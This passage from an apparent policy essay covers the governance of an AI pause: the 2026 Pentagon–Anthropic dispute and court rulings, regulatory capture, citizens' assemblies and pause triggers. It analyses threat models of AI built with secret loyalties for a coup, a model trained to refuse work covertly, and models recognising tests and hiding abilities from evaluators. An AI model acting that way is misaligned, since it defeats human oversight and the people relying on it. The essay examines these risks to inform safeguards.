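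3. A few people could get exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

A pause that stopped everyone would reduce all three risks, because AI would not become capable enough to pose them. It would also deal with company executives who might plan their own coup. But if a pause exempted one government laboratory, the people in charge of it would have the exclusive access described in the third risk, and they could use that access to build the loyal AI systems described in the first.

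*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers make and enforce rules against helping with a coup, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access. It also recommends that governments decide in advance what officials may use advanced AI for, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

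A badly designed pause could exempt a single laboratory, and that exemption would be more dangerous than the pause itself. The government would have no independent supplier of equally capable systems, and few outsiders would know enough to check the laboratory's work.

Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and armies still depend on people. The argument is a forecast about systems that could do nearly everything a soldier or an official does. But AI can take over some of that work before it can take over all of it. Reading and sorting huge amounts of information about citizens is probably one of the easier parts to automate, and it was one of two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon in early 2026.

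### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives this history, adds that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the Pentagon was using its models.

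Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have given Americans much protection.

The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. Emil Michael, who handled the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and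 turn down its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to provide its services without the limits. These threats contradicted each other, since Claude could not be both too dangerous for the government to use and essential to national security.

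Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Information reported that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Michael was still trading drafts with Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

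Each side was warning against a kind of capture. A company that can decide how an army uses its main tools has power that nobody voted for, and the Pentagon was entitled to worry about this. But it could easily have bought from someone else. Hegseth's ban on other companies' business with Anthropic did nothing to protect the chain of command, and it showed every other AI company what might happen if it refused.

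### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws about risky suppliers. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for the company. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and exceeded its authority under a 2010 law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

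The government's evidence included a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic had since shown that it could not reach a model after delivering it, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government was left arguing that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

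Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in the department's systems. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", and Judge Neomi Rao had described AI as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

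The majority fears a version of the secret loyalty that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes, and the fear is worth taking seriously. Even if Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery, it could in principle train the next one to refuse certain work without saying so, and the Pentagon's tests might miss this. But every other supplier could do the same, so if the danger is real, excluding the one company that stated its limits openly leaves most of it in place.

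The two rulings do not entirely conflict. The second lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not revive Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

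For a pause, when a court rules matters as much as how it rules. Judge Lin's final ruling came six months after the ban. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war. A government would surely call a pause a national emergency too, and judges might be just as reluctant to interfere. Anthropic could afford to wait because it had billions of dollars in revenue from other customers. A smaller company might have given in or gone bankrupt.

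The dispute also shows that although buying AI from several suppliers protects a government against a disloyal company, it lets a disloyal government look for a company that will do what the others refuse. Refusal would work better if employees across the industry joined in. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their companies had no legal duty to follow its example.

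During a pause, the government could threaten a company with more than a cancelled contract. It could exempt a cooperative company and shut down a stubborn one, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed that it can act within hours. An official who wanted a surveillance system might not need to mention the exemption, because the company would know who decided whether to renew it.

### Capture by companies

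Companies can also abuse a pause by shaping the rules to restrain their rivals more than themselves. Safety rules often carry a fixed cost that large companies can bear more easily. If a licence to develop frontier AI required spending $200 million a year on audits, secure buildings and staff, that would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 40 percent of the revenue of a start-up making $500 million a year.

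Something similar happened when the European Union began to enforce its privacy law in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Within a week of enforcement, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They tended to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising. The EU had not set out to help large American companies, which suggests that a law can favour large companies even if they have not captured the people who write it.

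A pause could have a larger and more lasting effect, because it would freeze the ranking of companies. Under the MIRI draft, today's leaders could keep selling their existing models, while nobody could legally train a new one with a comparable amount of computing. The best existing models would be scarce, like taxi licences in a city that had stopped issuing them. A treaty that kept them in use would need provisions on their price and who could buy access.

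But the leading companies would lose a lot from a real halt. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, make sense only if it can sell much better AI. A company trying to profit from regulation would probably prefer a mild slowdown, with limits set just above what it had already built and too high for most newcomers to reach cheaply. This is a reason to look closely at the thresholds in any pacing plan and at who supplied the figures.

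Amodei's proposals only partly fit the suspicion that AI companies support restrictions to protect themselves from competition. The chip controls he supports would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and his plan would leave Anthropic near the front of the field. But his rules would also restrict Anthropic and leave it liable for harm, and a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to propose that.

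In the worst case, a company could capture the state. If the army, the tax office and the regulator all relied on AI from one developer, its executives could build in a secret loyalty to themselves. A pause that exempted a single company would make this easier, so the Pentagon's concern about private vetoes deserves an answer, even from people who think the Pentagon treated Anthropic badly.

### Would a worldwide pause need worldwide policing?

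The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for strong global policing in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures inventions as balls drawn from an urn. Most have been useful or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anybody could have made a nuclear bomb at home with some glass, metal and electricity, for example, cities could hardly have survived, because a few people would have wanted to destroy them.

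Bostrom argues that states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and that the world cannot reliably solve the gravest problems between states when each has an incentive to cheat. He argues that general protection against "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, would require far more surveillance and much stronger global governance to fix both weaknesses.

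Critics sometimes treat Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a call for a world police state. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom ties the need for mass surveillance to a particular case, a biological technology with which one person could start a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government. He counts the possibility of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, as a reason in favour of both, and says the strength of this reason depends roughly on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

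For today's frontier AI, the main problem is getting states to agree, because only a few companies and governments can afford the data centres. A limit on large data centres is much narrower than policing individuals. It could exempt laptops, games consoles and even small business servers, and inspectors would not need to read anyone's messages.

Belrose warned in the 2023 debate that an effective treaty would involve some global tyranny, and this concern gets more serious the longer a pause lasts. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 16 in about eight years, which is the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters, and a single chip after ten and a half years. The pause would by then have moved into Bostrom's first gap, and enforcing it would mean watching private homes and offices.

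This calculation probably makes the problem look too urgent. The threefold rate comes from a period when companies spent enormous sums on research, which a pause would slow. But restricting research also requires policing, because officials would have to find out what scientists are working on and telling each other. Belrose's warning is therefore a weak objection to a pause of a few years on large data centres, but a serious one to a pause meant to last for decades.

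### A tyranny without neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different worry in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than the totalitarian states of the twentieth century. In his account, Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China relaxed their control after Stalin and Mao died because later leaders had less faith in the system and could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no freer neighbour to be compared with. If it also found a way to choose equally devoted successors, it could last indefinitely.

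Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 percent if only one country remained. He admitted that these figures involved guesswork, but he clearly thought that rival countries greatly reduce the risk.

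Most proposals for an international pause are far from a world government, since member countries would remain separate, keep their armies, courts and borders, and give up only some control over chips and training. An international monopoly on advanced AI is closer to what Caplan feared, because whoever controlled its systems might eventually be able to overpower every member. That risk would be small while its AI development was paused and would grow quickly if development resumed.

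Caplan wrote before today's AI existed and was mostly thinking of other technologies, such as drugs or genetic screening that could make people more obedient. AI could be better suited to keeping a government in power, because loyal AI officials would not grow old or compare their lives with those of people abroad.

A race to build advanced AI could also concentrate power, as it does in one version of *AI 2027*. A country or company that got far enough ahead could use its AI to disable its rivals, leaving it with no competitors or foreign critics. Someone who opposes a pause because it would concentrate power therefore has to compare it with an unrestrained race, not with the world as it is now.

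That comparison favours a narrow pause controlled by several governments, as long as none of them has an exempt laboratory. But a race in which five developers stay roughly level might spread power more widely than a pause that leaves one president in charge of the only working project.

### If one leader turns

A national and an international pause would leave different people in a position to resist an abuse.

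| | One government holds the pause | Several governments hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse an order? | In a democracy, companies can sue, legislators can withhold money, and soldiers and officials can disobey. In China, refusing is much more dangerous | Great powers can refuse. Under the MIRI draft, a smaller country that refused could face sanctions or force |
| Who can leave? | Researchers and companies can move abroad, unless the government stops them | States can withdraw, but under the MIRI draft only after giving up their large chip clusters |
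| Who can see what is done? | Courts, legislators and reporters, as far as secrecy laws allow. Foreign governments must rely on spies and satellites | Foreign inspectors too, though they may report to governments and not to the public |
| What if one leader turns? | Opponents at home have to stop the leader | Other members can also expose the leader and restart their own programmes |

The strongest argument for an international pause is that it would make a government's secret laboratory harder to hide. A president who ran one during a national pause would have to fool only his own country's legislators, judges and reporters, and he could classify the evidence. In a joint pause he would also have to fool inspectors from a rival state, who would have strong reasons to search thoroughly and whose careers he could not threaten. If they found the laboratory, their government could respond before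 the laboratory's AI systems were powerful enough to use.

Mutual inspection protects only against what the inspectors are there to find. Chinese inspectors in Virginia would look for forbidden training runs, but they would not object if the American government used existing models to watch its own citizens. American inspectors would likewise have no mandate to protect people in China. Two leaders who both wanted more control at home could use existing models to get it while fully complying with the pause.

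An international agreement could make some domestic abuses harder to undo. A new president can cancel a national emergency in a day, but might hesitate to dismantle a monitoring system that a rival country relies on as proof of compliance. A government that wanted to keep the monitoring could tell voters that the treaty required it, and a judge asked to end it would have to consider how China might react.

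## How could the public control a pause?

In a democracy, voters would control a pause mostly indirectly. Legislators could approve or end it, judges could stop officials from exceeding their powers, and employees and outside experts could report whether it was working. The table shows what each group could do at different times.

| Check | At the start | During the pause | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
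| Vote of the legislature | Approves the pause or confirms an emergency order | Holds hearings and controls the enforcement budget | Renews the pause or lifts it |
| Expiry date | Makes hesitant legislators readier to agree | Gives officials a deadline for showing results | Ends the pause if nobody renews it |
| Judicial review | Tests whether the law allows the order | Hears complaints about searches and exemptions | Stops officials from keeping powers that have lapsed |
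| Published reasons | The government states the danger it fears | It lists who has an exemption and why | It explains what has changed |
| Protected whistleblowers | Warn about dangerous unreleased systems | Report secret training | Report faked or suppressed safety tests |
| Independent evaluators | Measure how capable the systems are | Check that development has stopped | Test whether new safeguards work |
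| Citizens' assembly | Advises how much risk is acceptable | Reviews who is bearing the costs | Advises whether the risk is now low enough |

### Votes, deadlines and courts

A legislature's power depends heavily on what happens if it does nothing. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can renew an emergency every year unless Congress votes to end it, and he can veto that vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell short of the required two-thirds. If the emergency had needed Congress's approval to continue, the same votes would have ended it.

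Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave legislators more control. It expired after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. In September 2020 members renewed them by 330 votes to 24, but the debate lasted only 90 minutes and they had to accept or reject the powers as a whole. In an AI pause, separate votes on each power would let legislators keep the limit on training while ending, for example, searches of people's conversations with chatbots.

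An expiry date would let companies end a pause by blocking a single renewal. China might also refuse to give up chips in return for an American promise that could lapse within a year. A treaty needs protection against a leader who leaves on impulse. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from taking the United States out of NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and it could do the same for a pause treaty.

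Courts are better at deciding whether a law authorises an order than whether the danger that prompted it is real. The government withdrew the June order against Anthropic before a judge could rule on it, but a company that had to stop training for months would have more time to sue. It would also need the courts to act faster than they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

### Can outsiders see inside a company?

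Legislators and judges can do little if they know only what AI companies choose to tell them. This is a large part of Karpf's case against letting the companies pace themselves. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose huge fines.

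Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earned as much as its employees, he expects that the money would come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

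Karpf is right that evaluators are a weak check if the company can send them away. Compulsory access would fix that, and Amodei's November outline of a federal law, published after Karpf's article, includes embedded evaluators. But pay would still be a problem, because government inspectors also earn less than the people they inspect and may hope to join them. A law could fund evaluators through a levy on the whole industry and bar them for a few years from working for companies they had inspected.

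Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also thinks promises are not enough. Tang (2026) points out in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that companies switched refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, set a date for phasing out the harmful ones.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also called this a "significant breach of trust".

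The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

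According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain them further, so the public can't tell who is right. A company could fairly dismiss someone for leaking details that would help a rival copy its models. But if the researchers only answered questions from an evaluator that OpenAI had invited, the dismissals would be much harder to justify.

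Outsiders learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack from a detailed report METR published in late August. But the researchers said that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees with bad news may now hesitate to tell an evaluator.

A California law passed in 2025 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers able to investigate. It does not extend this protection to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. During a pause, a law could protect reports to approved evaluators. It could also let a judge read disputed messages in private, so that a company could protect real secrets without deciding alone what counts as one.

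### Landemore's assembly

Even an evaluator who is safe from dismissal may not reassure a foreign government. To help solve this problem, the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing trust that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to make safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing alone.

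Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than they need a world government to force them. Each side must be able to verify what the others are doing, and all need a witness they trust. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds cannot be that witness. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier developers and national governments.

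The argument fits the earlier race example only when both sides think racing is very risky. If a trusted witness then made each side 90 percent sure that the other had paused, pausing would score about 43 and racing about 34, so each side would do better to pause. A witness could therefore help two governments that fear the danger, but could not restrain one that considers it a hoax.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear from experts, discuss what they heard and vote. For a global assembly on climate change in 2021, the organisers randomly picked 100 points on a map, with densely populated areas more likely to be chosen. Local groups then recruited several people near each point, and a second draw selected one person for each point.

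Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a broader plan in August. It asks what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The plan has three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft within months.
2. A smaller group would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems guiding the discussion.
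3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the draft. The UN would be its natural convener.

An assembly's conclusions would have no legal force. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have cited for decades. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to shared safety research or favourable terms for buying chips. But other governments would have to impose those penalties, so an assembly could not stop a data centre by itself.

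An assembly could bind a single company more directly. Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board members with an assembly drawn from all over the world. If that assembly had the board's legal powers, it could order OpenAI to pause, though it would have no authority over Anthropic or a Chinese developer.

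An obvious weakness of the August plan's first stage is that the companies would run the consultation on how to restrain them. Landemore admits that their users may not represent humanity and that models can distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that 25 frontier models often showed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern this kind of AI-assisted discussion. Human assemblies would correct some of these problems, but only in the slower stages.

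Companies can also ignore what the public tells them. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model. The model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the one trained on the company's own. Yet Landemore notes that a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, again wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

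### What happened to earlier advice

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. One of the most successful was in Ireland, where 99 citizens and a judge met to discuss the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Parliament then held a referendum in which 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban, and it passed a law legalising abortion in December 2018.

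France's climate convention had less influence. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies, says the government implemented over 60 percent of the 149 proposals made by the convention's 150 members. But President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends. The government weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the eventual law set the limit at two and a half. In February 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

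The two records are hard to compare, because a government can count a heavily weakened proposal as implemented. But Ireland's assembly had the advantage that it could put a fairly simple question to the voters, while the French government could pick what it liked from a long list of proposals. Whether to continue a pause for another year is closer to the Irish question.

International assemblies have achieved less. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cited the four panels of 200 people that the European Union convened from across its member states. Those panels contributed to a conference that proposed ending national vetoes in most areas. On the day the conference closed in May 2022, 13 of the 27 governments published a paper opposing hasty changes to the EU's treaties. The global climate assembly asked for less, and DemocracyNext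 criticises its declaration for consisting of seven broad, one-sentence statements. One is that governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement, which gives them little guidance on what to do next.

An AI assembly's advice also needs people to campaign for it, because a government could otherwise ignore it. In Ireland, campaigners had spent years demanding a vote on abortion. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that people who want to make AI more democratic focus too much on discussion and random selection. He and Hahrie Han prefer a view of politics based on "contentious publics", in which people organise and press their demands.

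### What people tell pollsters

Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that public demand for AI regulation surged in 2026, but that people still disagree about what kind of regulation they want and who should impose it. He says polls give only "broad indicators" of these preferences. Three surveys from 2025 show how much people's answers depend on what they are asked.

FLI, which campaigns for a halt, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. According to its summary, 64 percent thought superhuman AI "should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable", or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. Because the question was about superhuman AI, the survey doesn't show that most Americans would stop work on today's frontier models.

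In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. But 79 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59 percent must have given both answers. These people might support a treaty that slowed every country but oppose a national ban that let China catch up.

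The Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. A pause run by the United States and China would therefore give control to the two powers that people trusted less.

None of these questions mentioned foreign inspectors in American data centres or the possibility of bombing a country that cheated. Support for slowing down might fall once opponents of a treaty described these terms. An assembly could test this better than a poll, because its members would hear about the drawbacks before they voted.

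### Is the public too slow and too poorly informed?

Assemblies are slow. The French convention took about nine months, and the Irish one began discussing abortion two years before the law passed. Either timetable could be too slow for dealing with a country that had started cheating. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* therefore proposes that assemblies instead work out what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They can do this before an emergency, when taking time is an advantage.

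They might face choices like the one Tang describes in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). She says translation and other AI tools known to be safe should keep accelerating, while computing power intended for poorly understood systems should go to safer uses. Officials could apply such a decision quickly in a crisis. Legislatures can also act fast when they have to, as South Korea's did when it voted down martial law overnight.

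Lack of expertise is a more difficult problem, as Michigan's experience shows. In 2018 the state's voters gave a commission of citizens, chosen largely by lot, the final say over electoral district boundaries. In *Lottocracy as a Protector of Democracy?*, Bagenstos (2026) considers the commission's first round of redistricting an overall success because the members were mostly political outsiders and their maps treated the parties fairly. He helped draft the reform, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also describes the commission's main failure in detail.

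The commission's voting rights experts wrongly told it to keep the Black share of the voting-age population between 35 and 45 percent in the Detroit area. The members followed this advice against their own judgment and over the loud objections of Detroit residents. A federal court then struck down several districts as unconstitutional racial gerrymanders. The commission had hired only one outside lawyer on voting rights, and its own general counsel mostly enforced that lawyer's advice.

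An AI assembly could easily make the same mistake, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans that would choose among constitutions for AI models. Its members would serve for two years after a three-month briefing, and CAISI would probably play a central role in vetting the briefing material. The briefing would help, but relying on one agency would repeat Michigan's error. Members would be safer if they heard from experts who disagreed with each other and hired their own advisers.

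Secrecy is harder to deal with. A government can't publish instructions for a cyberattack to prove that a model can carry one out, and it may have to protect a spy who revealed a foreign project. British courts sometimes use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see secret evidence and argue for the person it affects. A pause law could provide similar advocates for companies and let a few legislators see the full evidence. Whoever reviews the secret evidence also needs to hear the case against the government. From 1979 to 2012, the American court that rules on intelligence surveillance requests usually heard only from the government, and it rejected about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications.

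The government could still publish a lot, such as the limits it had set, who had exemptions and when the pause would end, without giving away dangerous details. Secrecy about those things would be a warning sign.

### Whose voters?

Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, but their vote on a pause would affect people everywhere. A pause might delay new medicines for people in other countries, while a decision to race would expose them to the danger too. Their lack of a vote is as much an objection to a national decision to continue as to a national pause. A pause is usually easier to reverse, since a later government can restart training but cannot undo a catastrophe.

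A global assembly would give everyone a chance of being heard. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. But the US government would be unlikely to accept the assembly's decisions as binding, and Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. Close votes would also be unreliable, because if 55 percent of humanity favoured a pause, a purely random group of 100 would have fewer than 50 supporters about 13 percent of the time.

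Governments could take advice from such an assembly and still require a vote in each national legislature. An official forum would need to receive the assembly's findings, and the UN's Global Dialogue is one candidate. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give citizens' discussions a central place in international AI governance, published recommendations for the next dialogue in July. A national parliament could reject the assembly's advice, but it would have to explain why to its voters.

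## What rules would any pause need?

To set up a pause, Congress or the negotiators of a treaty would have to specify what starts it, which work must stop, who is exempt, what happens to the idle chips, how officials punish a breach and how the pause ends. The trigger, the measured event or threshold that starts a pause, is probably the hardest of these to get right, and a vague one would give control of the pause to whoever interprets it.

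### What could start a pause?

Training compute is the easiest trigger to check in advance. A developer knows roughly how many operations a run will need, so an official can refuse permission before the model exists. The MIRI draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations works this way. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI thinks extra compute probably brings larger gains in reasoning training, a later stage in which models practise solving problems, than in the first stage. Better training methods also weaken a compute limit over time. Peter Barnett (2025) concluded in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute limits alone were unlikely to slow these advances much.

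Tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. However, such a test can only be run on a model that already exists, and testers can miss abilities they did not think to look for. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that such evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect. The tests may also become less reliable, because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

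A government that mainly fears recursive self-improvement could measure the speed of AI research. But METR's estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that a law requiring a pause once research reached double its earlier pace would have led to disputes over the method. Officials could instead measure how much of the research AI does. However, IFP points out that even full automation might only keep progress on its current trend, so this measure could trigger a pause when progress hadn't accelerated.

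| Trigger | When officials could know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better methods get more from the same compute |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Usually after training | A model may hide an ability, or nobody may test for it |
| Speed of AI research | Perhaps months after a speed-up begins | Estimates vary widely and companies hold the data |
| Predictive loss | During the first stage of training | It misses gains from later stages |

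### What perplexity measures

OpenAI favours predictive loss, which it usually expresses as perplexity. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text outside that collection.

Suppose a text has two tokens. The model gives the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token 1/8. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both correct tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability given to each correct one, the formula is:

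perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which is the loss. In the example, it falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's log-perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

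That range may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

### The OpenAI proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on Pachocki's idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

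Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because developers would have to prove their safeguards before going further. But the limit would need a number before anyone could break it.

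Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), in Chinese, gives the details.

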